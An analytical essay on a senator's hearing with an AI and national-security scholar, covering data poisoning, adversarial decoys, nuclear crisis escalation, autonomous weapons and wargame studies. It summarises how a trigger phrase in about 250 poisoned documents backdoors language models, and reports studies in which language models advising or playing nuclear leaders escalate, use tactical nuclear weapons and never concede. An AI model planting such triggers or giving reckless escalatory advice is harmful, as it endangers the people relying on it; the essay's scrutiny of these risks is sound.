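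The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill for fiscal 2027 would abolish the post of chief data officer for the intelligence community, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House committee's version would create a chief AI officer for the community, Federal News Network reported in *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Jensen might welcome one fewer office, but he also thought that AI was only as powerful as its data. The previous year's intelligence act passed as part of the defence bill. By mid-October the 2027 defence bill had passed the full House but only a committee in the Senate, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

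No public evidence connects these measures to Jensen's testimony. Many people had called for common formats, and the Pentagon's 2021 order came two years before he spoke.

### The school bus

Jensen's third imagined scenario is a hunt for mobile missile launchers. A clever enemy poisons the data, so every model misidentifies a school bus as a launcher. Leaders then lose confidence in models that are otherwise accurate.

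The scene treats two kinds of attack as one. In data poisoning, the enemy corrupts the examples a model learns from, for instance by adding pictures of buses labelled as launchers. In a decoy or evasion attack, the enemy shows the trained model something deceptive without touching the training data. Jensen illustrates poisoning with a "digital terracotta army", which is an example of a decoy.

Researchers have known about evasion since at least 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a school bus so slightly that a person would see no difference, but a neural network labelled it an ostrich. The same altered pictures often fooled other networks, so Jensen's phrase "every computer model" is more plausible for decoys than for poisoning, which would require the enemy to reach every training set. Physical objects are harder to disguise because they can be photographed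 from many angles, but researchers at MIT later 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most viewpoints.

People make such mistakes too. Jensen compared his scene to the hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991, when coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that many of the targets were decoys or trucks that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors. A model that sometimes mistakes a bus for a launcher might still do better than those crews.

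The most useful recent work on poisoning is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to the phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the extra clean data gave no protection.

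The study weakens Jensen's assurance to Warner that larger collections of data make tampering easier to detect. He may be right if someone compares sources, but in the study, adding more data did not make the poisoned documents less effective, and 250 documents are hard to spot among millions. The experiment used language models and a harmless effect, so it does not show how many poisoned pictures an enemy would need to make an image-recognition model miss a launcher.

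### What "99 per cent" means

Jensen said that even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time can do damage by being wrong once. When targets are rare, as in the malware example, most of such a model's alerts can be false. Suppose an area holds 100,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers, and the model correctly classifies 99 per cent of both launchers and other vehicles. It would raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be correct, even without enemy deception.

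A second sensor would remove most of the false alerts. If an equally accurate model checks the 1,010 alerts using radar, it keeps nearly all of the 10 launchers and only about 10 of the other vehicles, so about half of the remaining alerts are correct. This is perhaps the best argument for the interoperable data Jensen calls for. But the second check works only if the two models make independent mistakes, and a good decoy could fool both because it has the right shape in photographs and on radar.

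Jensen's footnote cites ergodic theory, which examines when the average over many cases matches what happens to one case over time. A good average is little reassurance when a single error can start a war. A leader who makes 100 decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one.

### Updates as an opening for the enemy

Rapid updating conflicts with protection against poisoning. A model that learns from battlefield footage learns partly from scenes the enemy has arranged. For example, an enemy could paint a white stripe on ordinary lorries and let drones film them for months. Analysts would correctly label each one a lorry, and the model might learn to associate the stripe with lorries. If the enemy then painted the stripe on its launchers, the model might mistake them for lorries. An ordinary test would miss this problem because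 none of its photographs would show a striped launcher.

The more often an agency retrains its models, the more chances the enemy has to corrupt the training data, and the less time anyone has to look for the corruption. Sharing data can spread the damage from one corrupted source to every agency's models. Analysts can limit the harm by recording where each image came from, mixing new footage with older data and investigating disagreements between the old and new versions of a model. These precautions take time, so an agency should update fast enough to keep up with the enemy and spend any remaining time on checking.

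Jensen warned about data poisoning and urged constantly updating models in the same statement, but did not say how to balance the two. Congress has taken up the danger. The 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon security policy for AI that covers data poisoning, and the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would fund research on how an adversary's AI systems interact with American ones.

### Open and closed systems

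Jensen wrote that authoritarian governments can centralise data and concentrate resources, which makes their systems more secure, but that closed systems "struggle to learn". He pointed to Chinese rules requiring generative AI to follow socialist values. Ding also listed censorship among the obstacles facing Chinese developers, along with a shortage of computing power and reliance on Western companies for new ideas. In 2023 ChatGPT still beat Chinese models on questions asked in Chinese.

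By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were only months behind the best closed American ones. Chinese companies narrowed the gap while working under the socialist-values rules, which is evidence against the claim that political control keeps a country's developers from learning. Some of their progress may have come from copying, though that is also a way of learning. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. The Chinese companies also published their weights, so a politically closed country has become the main supplier of open models.

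Benchmark scores do little to test Jensen's claim about governments and armies, because they do not measure whether a Chinese officer can report that a model has failed. Rubio told the hearing that authoritarian systems usually promote people who tell leaders what they want to hear. If so, a general might have an excellent model and still feed it flattering reports. Ding offered as a counterexample China's decent safety record in civil nuclear power and aviation, where people must report mistakes. He considered the reasons for that record an open research question.

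The 2026 intelligence act orders American agencies to remove DeepSeek's application from their national security systems, with exceptions for security purposes and research. The Senate's 2027 bill would extend the removal to products from any Chinese entity on three government lists. Souly's experiment is one reason for caution, since a downloaded model could contain a trigger that ordinary testing would not reveal. But adversaries may soon use some of these Chinese models, and the research exception lets American analysts study how they fail.

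## How AI could change a crisis between nuclear powers

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy debated in secret with his advisers for six days, then announced a naval blockade. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Jensen asked the senators to imagine the same crisis in 2030, with all sides using AI to read images, manage supplies and estimate each other's intentions.

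### The crisis in 2030

The trouble in Jensen's scenario begins with speed. In his written statement, Jensen expected "a tendency to speed up the crisis" even when leaders would do better to wait. At the hearing, he said the machines "wanted" to go faster, but software has no desires, so the pressure has to come from people. A president who gets an analysis in minutes will assume that the rival has one too, and may fear that the rival will act first.

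The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly supports this. On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards air strikes, and they settled on a blockade only after days of argument. If they had felt they had to decide at once, they would probably have bombed. But faster analysis need not lead to a faster decision. Analysts found the missiles a day after the reconnaissance flight, and Kennedy heard the next morning. A model that found them in minutes would have given him more time to debate the response before the missiles were ready to fire.

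Next, deepfakes and tailored propaganda stir up the public, which pushes officials to act. Meanwhile, the models become less reliable because both sides are behaving in ways that the training data do not cover. Finally, frightened leaders have to use the models' results. Jensen wrote that emotion, bias and flawed analogies shape decisions at this level as much as rational interests do. He feared that confusion would unleash "escalation and chaos".

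Ding mentioned a real case of frightened people misusing a machine's output, although he placed it in the wrong decade. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them.

### A leader misled by a model

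In Rubio's example, a flawed AI system leads an authoritarian government into war. He pointed out that the system would not have to be advanced for this to happen, as long as the government trusted it. Jensen agreed that this was a real concern and warned of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent because one side's actions affect the other in ways nobody intended.

Jensen also thought that models might help. He said Vladimir Putin had gambled on invading Ukraine after reading imperial history in his mansions, without a faulty model to mislead him. Good data could "steady that a bit". Jensen recommended back-channel talks with authoritarian governments, and a military so strong that a rival's model would be unlikely to rate it as weak.

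The Soviet Union once had a system like the one Rubio described. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted items to score Soviet power as a percentage of American power. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and the KGB regarded anything below 40 as dangerously inferior. Because Moscow had asked for signs of American war preparations, KGB officers abroad were also reporting signs they did not believe.

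This model alarmed its users rather than flattering them, partly because of American strength. A display of force that deters a leader tempted to attack can therefore frighten one who expects to be attacked. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an American strike in 1983, and those leaders did not act on the fear. But the case is evidence against Jensen's hope that strength will steady a rival's model.

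### Weapons that choose their own targets

Senator Heinrich read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as allowing systems to select and attack targets with no "human in the loop", meaning that no person approves each attack. He asked Jensen about the risk of escalation. Jensen replied that it was too late to ask whether to have such weapons, because "it's here". He said the important thing was to test them constantly and find the rare cases in which an attack is irrational overall but "makes perfect statistical sense at the moment".

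For example, software defending a ship might fire on any small boat that approaches fast, because most such boats in its data were attackers. During a truce, it could sink a coastguard vessel. Jensen said adjusting the model would not be enough to find cases like this. He wanted officers, and the elected officials who authorise them to use force, to practise such decisions in tabletop exercises so that they would not face them for the first time in a war.

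He added that there is still "someone flipping that switch". This offers limited reassurance, since the person who launches a swarm of drones may never see the targets it picks. Ding advised keeping a human in the loop for intelligence and surveillance systems. Senator Rounds observed that ships already carry weapons that respond to incoming threats faster than any person could decide. People make their decision earlier, when they choose to arm those weapons, and rehearsal prepares them for that choice.

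The United States used AI to help choose targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran and struck more than 13,000, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Even with a person approving every strike, that many targets leave little time to review each one.

### The hotline

Senator Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Colorado, asked Jensen to say more about the 2030 crisis. Jensen said that an earlier generation of leaders may have been "brilliant by slowing down crisis decision-making". His example was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which he said was a telex rather than a phone because typing makes leaders deliberate.

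Jensen was right about the hotline's equipment. It opened in August 1963 as a pair of teleprinter links, not the red telephone shown in films. Text spared leaders the risk of a hasty remark or a bad live translation. But the two governments built the link because messages had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October. Two days later, Khrushchev had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

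The hotline therefore sped up messages while leaving leaders time to think about them. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, not joining the war. A slower message might have arrived after Soviet commanders had drawn their own conclusions. Leaders in an AI-assisted crisis would also want to explain their actions quickly and take time over their decisions.

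Financial markets are a closer parallel for machine speed. Jensen mentioned "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse. During the May 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a key contract for five seconds, which was enough to break the loop, and prices began to recover. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader, but two nuclear powers would have to agree on one beforehand because nobody can impose it on them.

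Senator Ossoff asked how AI might do the work of the hotline or of arms inspections. Jensen suggested using models to simulate how a country hides weapons from inspectors, or to help analyse what inspectors collect. He said he would be content to start with faster image recognition.

### The games behind the claim

Jensen told Bennet that the scene came from tabletop games for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. These were almost certainly the games in *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias that CSIS published in June 2024. The agency helped fund the study, which opens with the question of what the Cuban Missile Crisis would look like "at machine speed".

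The games took place in early 2023, before the hearing. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups, one that knew the extent of Purple's AI and one that knew only that Purple had some. The scenario was otherwise the same for both groups, and the researchers had scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated no matter what the players did.

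In round one, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure at six levels of severity. In round two, Purple fired missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers as well as Orange personnel. In round three, Purple struck widely at both countries, hit Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In both of these later rounds, the players chose a military response and decided which part of Purple's military network to attack. They also rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

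The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures, including their mix of responses, the average severity of those responses, the parts of the network they attacked and the nuclear risks they saw. One significant difference appeared in round three, when players who were unsure about Purple's AI hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons. They argued that a stronger response would make up for what they did not know.

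CSIS also reports that mid-level signals made up 60 per cent of the unsure group's choices in round one (23 choices), against 36 per cent (14) in the other group. These figures imply about 77 choices, although 29 players choosing three each would have made 87. If every choice were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. But the choices were probably not independent, because each player made several after discussing the crisis with the others in the room. Mid-level was also only one of six levels that the researchers could have compared. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the groups, though it is worth testing again.

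The null results are also weak. With about 15 people in a group, a standard test would reliably detect only a huge difference, such as 25 per cent of one group choosing an option against 75 per cent of the other. Both groups also faced a rival that had AI, so the games included no crisis without AI for comparison. Jensen and his co-authors still wrote that the result "runs contrary" to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The result can at most suggest that how much players knew about a rival's AI made little difference early in the crisis.

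Jensen cited the games as evidence that machines hurry people, but they did not test this, because the players did not use AI themselves. He relied on what the players said to one another. Some wanted to slow the crisis by disrupting the systems that advised Purple's leaders. Others warned that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models with outdated information and make bad advice worse. These are useful ideas from experienced people, but they are predictions about how machines would affect a crisis.

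Jensen warned of chaos at the hearing, but his tone had changed by the 2024 study. In it, he and his co-authors told officials to "stop worrying about Skynet", the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and wrote that AI "does not pose risks on its own". They still thought that nuclear states might "inadvertently code their way to Armageddon", and they proposed talks on limiting attacks against the systems that inform a rival's leaders. Both times, Jensen attributed the danger to how people use AI. But the games had already been played when he testified, and he told Bennet about the discussions without mentioning that most of the measured comparisons had shown no difference.

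In his 2023 testimony, Jensen counted the rarity of crises as a weakness, because models have few examples to learn from. The 2024 study instead treats that rarity as a safeguard, because a model that has seen few wars will seldom predict one. Both can be true of the same warning system, which would raise few false alarms but might also miss a real attack.

### Language models in the leader's chair

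Researchers have since placed language models in simulated crises. The idea predates them, and Jensen reminded Bennet that the Pentagon had paid the RAND Corporation around 1980 to simulate whole campaigns with rule-based programs.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 400 scenarios written by specialists. A quarter of the scenarios dealt with escalation, and the rest with intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country rejects an old border treaty, and the model must advise it either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions by changing the countries' names.

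Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to give the United States and Britain more aggressive advice than they gave China or Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports this pattern for all eight models and includes France among the countries given more aggressive advice. An American official might therefore get more aggressive advice than a Chinese official who put the same problem to the same model.

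Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has no right answers. Sending troops is sometimes wise, so a model that escalates more is not necessarily worse. Each question also stands alone, so the benchmark cannot show what happens when two sides respond to each other for weeks. The seven models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but the finding that the choice of model affects the advice should last. Officials who use only one model have no way to notice this effect. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* uses the lab's results to argue that the American and Chinese presidents should discuss common benchmarks for crisis management.

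In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied crises that unfold over time. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

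At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser attacks by GPT-5.2. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. Khrushchev and Kennedy ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by making concessions to each other.

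Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight games, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear threats to the brink of all-out war. A test without a deadline would have made it look safe. This matters for Jensen's advice to slow a crisis down, because it suggests that a machine's recommendations can also worsen under pressure. But the models had no less time to think in the deadline games, so the pressure came from facing a last chance to avoid defeat rather than from haste. Leaders could ease that pressure by extending an ultimatum.

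The games probably exaggerate the danger. Each ended with a winner, and some of the instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again. One of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. No people played the same games, and officials given the same instructions might also have escalated. Governments would be more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a president, but a model that never suggests concessions would be a poor adviser in a crisis that only concessions can end.

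### Propaganda

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could deliberate in secret partly because newspapers that had learned some of the story held it back at his request. A president in 2030 could not count on that secrecy, since commercial satellites might reveal the missiles and anyone could publish the pictures. Jensen added that computational propaganda, meaning automated and targeted political messages, would put pressure on leaders to act before they were ready.

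Jensen gave no figures for how much such messages move public opinion. Senator King asked LeCun how feasible it would be to require labels on AI-generated images. LeCun said that hidden marks in pictures, video and sound would work if the whole industry adopted one standard, but that marking text was much harder. Senator James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, pointed out that Washington had no authority over developers abroad, such as those in the United Arab Emirates.

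A rival government would have no reason to label its fakes in a crisis. A single fake video of an attack might be enough if it convinced people for an hour that the attack had happened, even if it changed no one's politics. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes until officials denied the story. LeCun told the senators that the main problem with misinformation was its spread, not its creation. In a crisis, a quick and trusted denial might do more good than software that detects fakes.

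### Restraint

In January 2026 CSIS published *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, by Jensen and Erica Lonergan of Columbia University. They use "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. They do not discuss how leaders should behave once a crisis has begun.

The argument is still relevant to how often such crises would arise. Lonergan and Jensen write that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat", because nuclear weapons already protect the United States. They also note that advocates of restraint worry that alliances could draw the country into wars. In the 2023 games, Green State entered the crisis because of its treaty with Orange State. Without the treaty, it could have stayed out, but a rival might then have been more willing to attack Orange, or Orange might have built its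 own nuclear weapons.

The 2026 report's view of military staffing fits poorly with the testimony. Lonergan and Jensen suggest that the armed forces could shrink considerably if AI can replace soldiers with machines and "military intelligence officers" with algorithms. In 2023, Jensen had told the senators that trained people would decide whether AI was worth buying, and he relied on them to slow the machines down in a crisis. An agency that had replaced its intelligence officers would have fewer people able to do that.
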